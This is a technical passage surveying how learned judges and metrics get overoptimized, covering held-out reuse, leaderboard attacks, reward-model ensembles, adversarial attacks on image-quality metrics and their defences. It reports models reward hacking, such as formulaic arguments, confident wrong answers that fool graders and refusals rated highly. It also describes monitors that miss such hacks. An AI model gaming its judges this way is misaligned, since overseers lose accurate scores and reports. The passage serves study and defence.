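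Suppose a developer asks $m$ questions, each chosen in light of earlier answers. With probability at least $1-\beta$, every answer is within $\tau$ of the true average until the budget runs out, provided that the number of held-out examples is at least on the order of

$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\cdot \min\left\{B,\; \sqrt{B \ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau}\right)}\right\}.$$

The number of questions affects the required data only through logarithms, so it can be huge. The budget for failed checks matters much more, because allowing four times as many requires about twice the data. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy close to 50 percent.

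The theorem doesn't require the first estimate to come from a training set, so a developer could adapt the method to judges. The developer would use the training judge's average score as the first estimate and see the held-out judge's score only if the two differed by more than the threshold. Dwork and colleagues did not test this use.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses the narrower problem of competitions where entrants submit repeatedly and see their scores. It describes an attack on an ordinary leaderboard in which an entrant submits $k$ sets of random guesses at the hidden yes-or-no labels, keeps the sets that are right at least half the time, and combines them by majority vote. The combined guesses beat chance on the leaderboard's $n$ labels by an amount that grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$, but do no better than chance on any other labels.

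The Ladder reports a new score only when it clearly beats the entrant's previous best. Let $R_S(f_t)$ be the measured error of submission $t$, $R_t$ the error shown on the leaderboard, and $\eta$ the smallest improvement that counts. Then

$$R_t = \begin{cases} R_S(f_t) \text{ rounded to a multiple of } \eta & \text{if } R_S(f_t) < R_{t-1} - \eta, \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This is enough if entrants care only about whether they have improved on their best result, an assumption that the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the leaderboard principle. With a suitable $\eta$, the leaderboard's error after $k$ submissions is, with high probability, at most on the order of

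$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With 4,000 labels, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises this bound by about 11 percent, whereas $\sqrt{k/n}$ grows tenfold. No method can guarantee an error below the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. The Ladder's guarantee assumes that each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that the Ladder gives no protection if an entrant opens a new account for every submission, because a new account has no previous best to beat.

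Honest competitors may do much less damage than the attack suggests. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions to a photo-quality prediction contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts such contests. They found little overfitting on the ordinary leaderboard, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking. They suggest that people who use held-out data only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are already, in effect, following the Ladder.

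For a learned judge, both methods keep the reported score close to the average the judge would give on unlimited new prompts, but that average may itself be wrong. The refusals that Liu and colleagues found got high gold scores on 1,000 instructions the model had never seen, so the problem was not overfitting to the test prompts. Releasing less information makes a judge's errors harder to find, but it can't correct errors that the training judge shares.

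### Rules for a held-out judge, and what they cost

The held-out judge should come from a different lineage than the training judge, which requires checking both the network the training judge started from and the source of its labels. Liu and colleagues' training judges were Qwen3 models and their gold judge came from OpenAI, but the reasoning judges among them were trained on text the gold judge generated. A developer who reserves the best available judge for evaluation therefore has to train on labels from a weaker one. Even then, the separation is incomplete because strong judges from different companies share many mistakes.

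Developers should also query the held-out judge rarely. They can use a separate validation judge to choose checkpoints and settings, and save the held-out judge for the few decisions that matter most, such as whether to release a model. But they may then discover a failure late. Liu and colleagues' training runs took about 120 hours, so developers who checked only at the end could spend five days training a useless model.

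Developers sometimes keep a large judge out of training simply because it is slow to run. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training AI agents, reserves its language-model judge mainly for held-out reports, because calling it for every output would slow training a great deal for little benefit. A small classifier can score outputs during training instead. If that classifier learned from the same judge, the setup would resemble Liu and colleagues' direct judges, where the held-out judge did detect the reversal. The toolkit also picks the judge's prompt at random for each call so that a model can't adapt to one wording. This may stop tricks that depend on the wording, but rewording did not help against the invented rules.

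A third precaution is to keep the judge, its test prompts and its scores for individual outputs private. Anyone can run a public judge thousands of times on their own computer, even if official submissions are limited. Kaggle withholds the test labels and ranks final entries on a portion of the test data that never affects the public leaderboard. However, secrecy prevents outsiders from reproducing the result, so they have to trust whoever runs the evaluation.

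Finally, developers should replace the judge on a schedule, before people have had time to adapt to it. Scores from the old and new judges are not directly comparable, so both have to grade the same outputs during a changeover. This can be practical even for thousands of outputs. *User as Code* (Bojie Li, 2026), a paper on memory for AI assistants, used a second judge to regrade all 7,700 answers in its experiments. The ranking of the systems stayed the same, and Cohen's kappa between the two judges was at least 0.74 for every system (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But the paper does not describe training any of these systems to score well with the first judge, so its result is little evidence of how well two judges would agree after heavy optimization.

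These rules reduce the risk, but they might not have exposed the refusals, which Liu and colleagues found by reading the outputs.

### Anthropic's three-way split

In the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic says it separates the data for fixing a problem from the tests for finding one. If monitoring or audits reveal bad behaviour, staff build a small, fixed test that recreates the problem and use it to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix comes from neither that test nor the monitoring and audits. Anthropic says it treats the monitoring and audits as a "test set" and does not train against them or repeatedly adjust fixes to satisfy them. It also uses marker strings to keep public alignment tests out of the training data. These are mostly checks for misbehaviour rather than judges of quality, but they too can lose their value if they become optimization targets.

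The separation is incomplete. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring influences training indirectly, because staff act on the findings. A technical error also gave the code that assigns rewards access to the model's private reasoning in about 8 percent of reinforcement-learning episodes, despite the company's policy of not training on that reasoning. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic is unsure how much this changed the models' reasoning but considers the risk of overfitting to its alignment tests low.

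Anthropic's monitor detected about 90 percent of a set of realistic reward hacks often enough to count them as severe. It did not reliably detect, for example, a wrong answer stated so confidently that a grading model accepted it. The monitor and the grader can evidently miss the same hack, even though Anthropic does not train against the monitor.

Another concern is that the judge may be closely related to the model it grades. In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), a commentary on that model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz relays the forecaster Peter Wildeford's complaint that Opus 4.6 itself or other Claude models did much of the evaluation. Keeping such a grader's scores out of training prevents the model from learning to exploit them directly, but does not remove errors the two already share.

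## Do ensembles of judges resist optimization?

A developer can train a model against an ensemble of several judges at once, instead of saving a second judge for evaluation. The hope is that an output that exploits one judge's errors will score badly with the others.

### Ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules for turning the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ of $k$ judges into one reward. They took the mean, took the minimum, or subtracted a penalty for disagreement from the mean:

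$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\min} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{pen}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2.$$

The next table applies the rules to four invented answers, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Answer | True quality | Five judges' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 | 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 1.8 |
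| Better, but one judge underrates it | 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | 3.0 | −1 | 1.0 |
| Trick that works on three judges | −3 | 8, 8, 8, −3, −3 | 3.6 | −3 | −10.9 |
| Trick that works on all five | −3 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8.0 | 8 | 8.0 |

If the system can produce only the first three answers, the mean picks the trick. The minimum and the penalty reject the trick, but they also pass over the best answer because one judge underrates it. Once the system finds the trick that works on all five judges, every rule picks it.

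These rules require the judges to score on the same scale. A reward model learns only the differences between answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to all its scores for that prompt would change none of its choices, but its score might then never be the minimum. To address this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained each reward model to keep the scores in every pair centred on zero. Kovacs and colleagues averaged each translation's rank under the different metrics instead of its scores.

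A fourth approach is to change the judges' weights during training. If each judge has a target score, the developer can drop the judges whose targets the system has already met and give the most weight to the judge whose score is furthest from its target. This resembles taking the minimum of the judges' scores, but it applies to the system's average results rather than to single outputs.

### What averaging can remove

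In the $q + e$ model, suppose each of $k$ judges has error variance 1 and any two judges' errors correlate at $r$. The variance of the summed errors consists of $k$ variances of 1 and $k(k-1)$ covariances of $r$. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the error variance of the mean:

$$v = \frac{k + k(k-1)r}{k^2} = r + \frac{1-r}{k}.$$

Adding judges shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change $r$, so the error they share never averages out. The best of 100 outputs then has an average score of $2.51\sqrt{1+v}$. Quality accounts for a share $1/(1+v)$ of that score, so the true gain is $2.51/\sqrt{1+v}$.

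| Judges | Error correlation | Error variance of the mean | Winner's score | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.0 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.17 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.07 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.75 | 2.29 |

Selecting with five independent judges produces a larger real gain than selecting with any number of judges whose errors correlate at 0.5. The correlated ensemble also still inflates the selected system's score, so it would rank that system above any rival with a real gain between 1.98 and 3.17.

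When the mistakes of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $r$, the judges are equivalent to $k/(1+(k-1)r)$ independent ones, a number that never exceeds $1/r$. Five judges with $r = 0.5$ are equivalent to 1.7 independent judges. The ten small judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, whose mistakes had an average correlation of 0.21, are equivalent to 3.5.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) does the same calculation for nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. The models' errors correlated at 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. A majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the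 best single model 71.8 percent. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91 percent of the time. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

Nobody had optimized anything against those judges. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, add the effect of best-of-n selection. If the judges' errors average zero and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the winner's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

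$$\sqrt{2v\log n}.$$

Cutting $v$ from 1 to 0.6 lets $n$ grow from 100 to about 2,150 before this limit returns to its original value. Such an ensemble therefore allows considerably more optimization, but still a limited amount.

A penalty for disagreement cannot get around the shared error either. Suppose each judge's error is $e_i = c + u_i$, where $c$ is common to all the judges and the $u_i$ are independent. Then

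$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{k}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{k-1}{k}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

The common error $c$ adds to the error of the mean but has no effect on the judges' disagreement. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the judges' scores alone can distinguish a good output from a bad one that they all overrate. If an output's true quality falls by some amount and every judge's error rises by the same amount, all the scores stay the same. Telling the two outputs apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble or an assumption about its errors.

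### Ensembles under optimization

Coste and colleagues trained an ensemble of five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and used a larger reward model as the gold judge. When the ensemble chose among up to 12,500 answers, taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement between judges led to no overoptimization, even with a quarter of the training labels reversed. Using the mean alone did lead to overoptimization with those noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty stopped it. A single judge needed a KL penalty 20 times as large to stop it, which noticeably lowered the final quality. Going from four judges to five made little difference.

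Eisenstein and colleagues used people's preferences as training labels and got less encouraging results. They compared ensembles whose judges shared a pretrained network and differed only in the seed for fine-tuning with ensembles of five separately pretrained networks. With the largest judges, summaries chosen by a single judge beat the unoptimized system's in 85.3 percent of cases on average, compared with 87.3 percent for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90 percent for one with separate pretraining. The rule for combining the judges mostly made little difference.

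In reinforcement learning, even the ensembles of separately pretrained judges rewarded the wrong things. In one task, a chatbot wrote about 50 percent of its answers as lists, compared with about 8 percent in the preference data. In another, summaries doubled in length. The individual judges in the ensemble mostly encouraged the same habits. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that judges disagree usefully about borderline cases, but that optimization pushes outputs far from the training data, where all the judges extrapolate in the same wrong way. They also found more reversal when the evaluator was a language model that had not seen the preference data than when it was trained on the same data as the ensemble.

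*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains mathematically why averaging helps. It uses the distance between two rewards to bound the difference between the gains under them, and derives how fast that distance shrinks as more reward models, such as those from different training runs, are averaged. But averaging more models does not remove a mistake that they all make.

The best evidence for ensembles comes from people's ratings of translations. Kovacs and colleagues had a language model write 128 candidate translations of each sentence, then picked the one with the best average rank across a mix of learned metrics and formulas that count matching words or characters. In professional-style error annotation of 400 passages in each of six language pairs, these translations were significantly better than the model's default output. Selection by a single metric had generally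 failed to beat that output. The formulas may have helped by erring in quite different ways from the learned metrics, though the ratings don't isolate their effect.

Using a more sophisticated rule to combine the judges' scores seems to matter less. Afrin and Shihab compared six rules for picking one of 32 answers that a very small language model gave to each school mathematics problem. With five judges, the mean picked a correct answer to 12 of 120 test problems. The minimum, the penalty and a weighting based on error correlations each got 13, and the best single judge got 9. None of these differences from the mean is statistically clear. The five-judge ensemble had a clearer advantage, of 2.8 percentage points, when the comparison covered all five single judges, and its scores were also less inflated. But perfect selection would have found a correct answer to 44 of the problems, so the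 ensemble missed most of the possible gain.

Longer training is a harder test of an ensemble. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a language model on school mathematics without showing it the right answers. The four evaluators were the model itself and frozen copies of three models from other developers. Each gave the probability that an answer was correct, and the reward was the average of the logarithms of these probabilities. Averaging logarithms is fairly cautious, because a probability near zero from one evaluator can lower the reward a great deal.

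Accuracy rose at first, then fell with continued training while the reward kept rising, as had happened with a single evaluator. The model learned to write formulaic arguments that most of the evaluators accepted. In the single-evaluator case, such arguments included assurances that the model's answer was "the only logical conclusion". The four evaluators were not all independent, because one was the model in training, but the other three were frozen models from different developers, and they did not prevent the drop in accuracy. Giving a single evaluator the correct answer in 1 percent of its prompts largely prevented it, which fits Afrin and Shihab's argument that the missing information has to come from outside.

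Image generators show the same delay. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a generator trained on GenEval, an automatic check that a picture contains the objects in the prompt, produced simplified scenes with missing backgrounds. Adding HPS, the reward model for human preference, delayed these shortcuts and made them milder, but they could still take over with enough training, so the paper recommends stopping early. When Hong and colleagues combined HPS with an object detector, the malformed objects remained.

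### Training on ten encoders at once

In *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) tried a much larger ensemble, with image encoders as the judges. They started with the generator that had done best against real photographs in Yang and colleagues' human vote.

To grade generators they used the sliced Wasserstein distance. It projects the features of generated and training images onto a random direction, sorts both lists of values and compares them rank by rank, then averages over 1,024 directions. They divided each distance by the one for real validation photographs and averaged the ratio over 14 encoders:

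$$\mathrm{SW}_{r^{14}} = \frac{1}{14}\sum_{j=1}^{14}\frac{\mathrm{SW}_j(\text{generated},\, \text{training})}{\mathrm{SW}_j(\text{validation},\, \text{training})}.$$

Real validation photographs score 1, and higher scores are worse. Yang and colleagues had earlier averaged a similar ratio of Fréchet distances over six encoders and warned that the average does not replace human evaluation.

For training, Feng and colleagues used a different distance, the maximum mean discrepancy. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the features of two generated images, and $y$ and $y'$ those of two real ones. The squared distance is

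$$\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y) + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y'), \qquad k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The function $k$ is near 1 for similar features and near 0 for very different ones. Reducing the distance therefore makes generated images more like real ones (the middle term) and less like one another (the first term), which stops the generator from repeating the same few pictures. The last term doesn't depend on the generator.

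They first trained on a single encoder, DINOv2, which captures what a picture shows much better than Inception does. After 1,000 steps, the DINOv2 ratio had fallen from 1.81 to 1.01, practically the level of real photographs. Some pictures improved a great deal, and a lizard became hard to tell from a photograph, but a typewriter still had implausibly arranged keys. In a separate run on DINOv2 alone, its ratio fell from 1.93 to 1.25, while the average over all 14 encoders fell only from 2.09 to 2.01. A good modern encoder can evidently saturate much as FID did.

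Feng and colleagues then trained on ten of the 14 encoders together. For each encoder $j$, let $s_j$ be the generated images' distance and $b_j$ the distance for real validation photographs. Encoders with $s_j \le b_j$ get no weight. The others share a fixed total in proportion to

$$\exp\left(\frac{s_j - b_j}{\tau\,\bar{e}}\right),$$

where $\bar e$ is the average excess and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the worst encoder. The idea is that a viewer judges a picture by its most obvious fault. In a 100-step comparison, these adaptive weights barely changed the 14-encoder average, which fell from 2.09 to 1.88, against 1.90 with equal weights. They made more difference to the worst encoder, whose ratio fell from 4.83 to 3.49, against 4.06. Feng and colleagues do not claim that this made the pictures look better.

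The full run lasted 4,000 steps. The table gives the ratios before and after the run, including those for each of the four held-out encoders.

| Encoders | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 2.05 | 1.30 |
| Ten used in training | 2.08 | 1.20 |
| Four held out | 1.98 | 1.54 |
| – DINOv2 | 1.81 | 1.35 |
| – SigLIP | 2.63 | 1.90 |
| – RADIO | 2.14 | 1.56 |
| – FLUX autoencoder | 1.35 | 1.36 |

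Training closed 81 percent of the gap to real photographs on the encoders it used, but only 45 percent on the held-out ones. The headline score of 1.30 is therefore somewhat too favorable, and 1.54 is fairer. Even at 1.54, the new generator beats every other generator in the comparison. The closest is its own starting point, at 1.98.

### Can the 14-encoder score be gamed?

Feng and colleagues argue that because they never train on the sliced Wasserstein distance, "a gain rules out reward hacking", but their own figures contradict this. Yang and colleagues had trained the starting generator on Fréchet distances, so it had not been trained on the sliced Wasserstein distance either. Yet with Inception and the masked autoencoder, two of the encoders used in that earlier training, the generator's ratios were 0.67 and 0.60, better than real photographs get. Changing the formula offers limited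 protection when both formulas compare the same features, because a fault that doesn't change the features can't change either distance.

The held-out encoders are a better check, but most are related to the training encoders. DINOv2 and SigLIP each have a newer version in the training set, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, and RADIO learned from several other encoders. The exception is the FLUX autoencoder, which compresses pictures for an image generator, and it is the only one of the four whose ratio did not improve. The gains on the other three might therefore come partly from shared errors. But the FLUX autoencoder is a doubtful judge of realism by itself. It gives a ratio of 0.48 to an older generator whose 14-encoder score is 3.87.

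Feng and colleagues used PickScore, the version of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences, as an outside check. It rated the new generator's picture above the starting generator's in 71.2 percent of 4,000 matched pairs. This is evidence of a real improvement, but PickScore is itself a learned judge, and CLIP was one of the ten training encoders.

PickScore also preferred the generated pictures to real photographs 63.6 percent of the time. This is not necessarily a mistake, since a clean, typical picture of a dog may be more attractive than a badly lit snapshot, but PickScore is not measuring how close the pictures are to real photographs. The 14-encoder score still ranks the generated pictures behind real photographs. Yang and colleagues' voters preferred real photographs to the starting generator's pictures, but nobody has held such a vote on the new generator's.

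Feng and colleagues put uncurated samples from the two generators side by side and found them hard to tell apart, even though the generators scored 1.30 and 2.05. They conclude that only a score for whole sets of images can show the difference. They may be right, because a set can lack variety even if every picture in it looks fine. But the score may also measure differences that viewers would never notice or care about.

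The outside check is weaker still in their second experiment, which turned FLUX.2 [klein], a four-step text-to-image model, into a one-step model. The one-step version scored 0.826 on GenEval, against 0.794 for the original, and 22.76 on PickScore, against 22.58. However, the researchers had used both metrics to choose the images it learned to match. For each of about 83,000 captions, they generated 24 images with the original model and kept the three with the highest PickScores. They also added 53,800 images that were made from GenEval's own test prompts and that GenEval's detector had marked correct. The training objective contains neither metric, but filtering the data by both also optimizes for them, so the higher scores are poor evidence that people would prefer the one-step version.

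Large ensembles also leave fewer judges for evaluation. Each encoder added to training makes the ensemble harder to exploit, but it also makes related encoders weaker checks. After ten of the 14 encoders had been used in training, only one of the remaining four had no obvious relative among the ten, and that one provides little information about realism.

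## Can the judge itself be made harder to exploit?

A developer can try to fix the existing judge instead of adding more. Most defences for image metrics limit how much a small change to the pixels can affect the score. The other option is to keep retraining the judge on outputs from the system it is used to train.

### Flattening the score

The one-step attack moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models*, point out that the largest possible change in score is therefore about

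$$\varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

In the earlier example with 268,203 pixel values, the sum is about 2.7 points per brightness step, so ten steps add 27 points. Halving the sum would halve the damage. The team trains the metric with a penalty on an estimate of this sum, which they get by taking one small step $h$ along the sign of the gradient, $d$:

$$L = L_{\text{quality}} + \lambda\left(\frac{f(x+hd)-f(x)}{h}\right)^2.$$

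Under the one-step attack, the penalty raised HyperIQA's rank correlation with human ratings from 0.02 to 0.81, but it lowered the correlation on unaltered photographs from 0.90 to 0.86. Other metrics gained less. Under attack, DBCNN rose from −0.32 to 0.20, and LinearityIQA only from −0.38 to −0.35. The formula holds only for small changes, so an iterated attack can still reach places where the score is steeper.

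### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training attacks a model during training and teaches it the right answers for the attacked images. This is straightforward for a classifier, because an attacked photograph of a cat still shows a cat. For an image-quality metric, the right score is unknown, because the attack can lower the image's quality and nobody has rated the attacked version. One workaround lowers the original rating according to a formula such as SSIM, but the metric may then learn that formula's mistakes.

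Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026), in *BiRQA*, use the images' ranking by human rating instead. In each batch of 16, they leave eight images clean as anchors and attack the rest. An attacked image should still score between the two anchors whose human ratings are just below and just above its own, and training penalizes any score outside that interval. Suppose the anchors' scores are accurate to within 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, the nearest anchors' ratings are within 0.25 points of each image's rating, and no score falls more than 0.1 points outside its interval. Then no score in the batch can be off by more than the sum of these, 0.45 points. This bound assumes that the attack is barely visible, and it doesn't cover new images or stronger attacks.

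The next table gives rank correlations with human ratings for four versions of BiRQA, a full-reference metric. AutoAttack is a standard suite of strong attacks. All attacks could change each pixel value by at most eight brightness levels.

| Training | Clean images | One-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.954 | 0.568 | 0.350 |
| Adversarial, original ratings | 0.902 | 0.571 | 0.357 |
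| Adversarial, adjusted ratings | 0.907 | 0.801 | 0.560 |
| Adversarial, anchored | 0.941 | 0.832 | 0.597 |

Reusing the original ratings reduced accuracy and brought almost no benefit. The anchored version performed almost as well on clean images, and on four attacks it wasn't trained on, its correlations rose from 0.30–0.57 to 0.60–0.83. But 0.60 is far below 0.94, so a determined attacker can still do a lot of damage.

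### Building robustness into the network

In *Robustness as Architecture*, Meleshin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2025) change the network's structure by inserting a layer that performs an orthogonal transformation. Like a rotation, this transformation preserves the distance between any two inputs, so it can't amplify a small difference. They then remove a tenth of the weights and retrain briefly. The table compares this defence with the other two. The gains combine attacks of five sizes, and a lower gain is better.

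| Metric | Defence | Correlation, clean images | Gain, one step | Gain, eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | None | 0.926 | 0.409 | 1.821 |
| Linearity | Gradient penalty | 0.904 | 0.305 | 1.479 |
| Linearity | Adversarial training | 0.855 | 0.365 | 1.373 |
| Linearity | Orthogonal layer | 0.921 | 0.261 | 1.481 |
| KonCept512 | None | 0.915 | 0.359 | 1.190 |
| KonCept512 | Gradient penalty | 0.794 | 0.122 | 0.250 |
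| KonCept512 | Adversarial training | 0.815 | 0.062 | 0.078 |
| KonCept512 | Orthogonal layer | 0.884 | 0.244 | 0.534 |

Adversarial training nearly eliminated the gain for KonCept512 but lowered its correlation by 0.10. For Linearity, every defence left at least three quarters of the eight-step gain. On a third metric, TReS, the orthogonal layer barely changed the eight-step gain (1.084 against 1.086). The layer reduces accuracy only slightly, but it is weakest against iterated attacks, which most resemble training by gradient descent.

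### Cleaning the image before scoring it

A developer can also try to remove the attack from the image before scoring it, without changing the metric. Gushchin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial purification for no-reference image-quality metrics*, tested 16 such methods and explained why they suit classifiers better than quality metrics. Blurring a photo of a cat doesn't change its correct label, but it does change the quality that the metric is supposed to measure.

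*Guardians of Image Quality*, the benchmark by Gushchin and colleagues, compared 25 defences against 14 attacks. The table gives average rank correlations with human ratings for several cleaning methods on seven no-reference metrics. In the last column, the attack takes the cleaning into account.

| Cleaning | Clean images | Attacker unaware | Attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.45 | – |
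| Mirroring | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| JPEG compression, differentiable version | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Adding random noise | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Resizing | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

Mirroring an image before scoring it probably works because a mirrored photograph looks about as good as the original, while the attack's pattern no longer lines up with the metric's weaknesses. An attacker who knows about the mirroring only has to compute the pattern for the mirrored image. Results varied a lot between metrics and attacks, and no defence worked in every case.

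For optimization, the last column matters most. If a developer trains a system through a judge that cleans its inputs, the cleaning is part of the judge, so the gradient passes through it too. Ordinary JPEG compression is an exception because it has no usable gradient, but reinforcement learning can still train against the judge because it doesn't need a gradient from it.

### Averaging over random transformations

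Mirroring fails because it is predictable. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, therefore apply a new random transformation $T$ to both images each time and average the LPIPS distance over many draws:

$$d_{\text{E-LPIPS}}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_T\left[d_{\text{LPIPS}}(T(x),T(y))\right].$$

The transformations shift, flip and shrink the images, swap their colour channels and change their brightness. The team also randomly switches off about 1 percent of the network's units and makes the metric compare more of the network's layers.

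The test pulled an image towards a completely different picture while keeping its measured distance from the original no greater than that of a slightly noisy copy. Under LPIPS, the image could move about 16 times as far in pixel values as the noisy copy had. Under E-LPIPS, it moved only 3 times as far, even though the attack was designed with full knowledge of the random transformations. Each group of transformations lowered the figure further, so no single group explains the improvement.

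E-LPIPS predicted people's choices about as well as plain LPIPS, with 69.2 percent accuracy compared with 68.7 and 70.1 percent for two versions of LPIPS. It is slower when a precise score is needed, because Kettunen and colleagues recommend averaging at least 300 draws. For training, one draw per step is usually enough.

They also used E-LPIPS as a training objective, which few studies of these defences do. Networks trained on it to remove noise or enlarge pictures did slightly but consistently better than networks trained on LPIPS. Training on LPIPS sometimes led to strange results with certain network designs, while training on E-LPIPS never did. The researchers judged the results from numerical scores and their own inspection, without a panel of viewers.

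### A guaranteed limit on the score

None of these defences rules out a stronger attack. Randomized smoothing does, within limits. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, scores each copy and reports an average or, in the version used here, the median. Let $G(x)$ be that median, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, and $q_p$ the score below which a share $p$ of the noisy copies of $x$ fall. For every change $u$ with a length $\lVert u\rVert_2$ (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes) of at most $\varepsilon$,

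$$q_{\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma)} \;\le\; G(x+u) \;\le\; q_{\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. If $\varepsilon$ is half of $\sigma$, for example, the new score must lie between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the original image's noisy scores. This works for any network because changing the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds still largely overlap. In practice, the percentiles come from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

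The noise itself makes pictures harder to judge. Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2025), in *FS-IQA*, reduce this cost by adding noise to the network's features instead of the pixels. They convert the feature noise $\sigma_f$ into a limit on pixel changes,

$$\varepsilon_x = \frac{\sigma_f}{\lVert J\rVert_2},$$

where $\lVert J\rVert_2$ is the largest factor by which the network can stretch a small pixel change as it computes the features. At a noise level of 0.5, the correlation with human ratings averaged 0.91 for three no-reference metrics and 0.89 for three full-reference ones. The best earlier methods reached 0.70 and 0.50. A no-reference score takes 33 milliseconds, or 6.9 seconds with its guarantee.

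The comparison somewhat favors FS-IQA, because the same noise level in features and in pixels doesn't give the same $\varepsilon$. The conversion also treats the network as linear near the image, so the limit is an estimate rather than a strict guarantee. In a test with larger changes, the scores of undefended KonCept512 rose by up to 60 percent, while those of the FS-IQA version fell. But Shumitskaya and colleagues seem to have computed these attacks on the undefended metric, and the mirroring results show how misleading such a test can be.

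### Small changes and large ones

These guarantees cover only very small changes. In the Guardians benchmark, the smoothing methods that guarantee an unchanged quality class did so for changes of length up to about 0.19. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, changing every value in one of the benchmark's 512 by 384 images by a single brightness level gives a length of 3.0. Brightening the whole image by 5 percent of the scale gives about 38, some 200 times the guaranteed limit. The oversaturated colours and duplicated limbs that trained image generators produce also far exceed that limit.

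Enlarging the limit wouldn't solve the problem, because the guarantee bounds how much a score can change, and the score may be wrong to begin with. A metric that gave every picture 50 out of 100 would be perfectly robust. If a metric overrates a picture of a person with three arms, the guarantee means it will also overrate almost identical pictures.

MANIQA, for example, had the lowest average gain in the benchmark of pixel attacks, and when Liu and colleagues tested it with Zhang and colleagues' attack, it ranked the test images exactly as before. Yet it scored the clean image higher in only 39 percent of the artifact pairs that Hong and colleagues collected. *DeSRA* (2023), a paper on removing artifacts from super-resolution, likewise shows MANIQA scoring images with obvious artifacts above cleaner versions. Robustness to pixel changes still helps against the fine patterns that gradient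 descent can produce, but a developer has to test separately for faults that people would notice.

### Retraining the judge on the system's outputs

Developers can train a judge to recognize those faults by including outputs that contain them in its training data. They optimize the system, collect new human preferences between its outputs, train a new judge on those preferences, and optimize again.

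Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this loop with a small language model, using a larger gold judge in place of people. Each round added preferences on 1,000 instructions. The gap between the judge's score and the gold score narrowed each round, but improvements mostly levelled off after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the model had moved more than about 200 nats from the original. In the fourth, it stayed positive when each round restarted from the original model.

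Pooling the preferences from all rounds worked best, partly because it provided more data. But judges trained only on the latest 1,000 preferences also prevented the collapse, so fresh examples help even without more data. Keeping the old examples presumably helps the new judge still detect earlier faults.

The starting point for each round also mattered. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's model, it often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds. Training against a better judge evidently can't always fix a model that has already overoptimized against a worse one.

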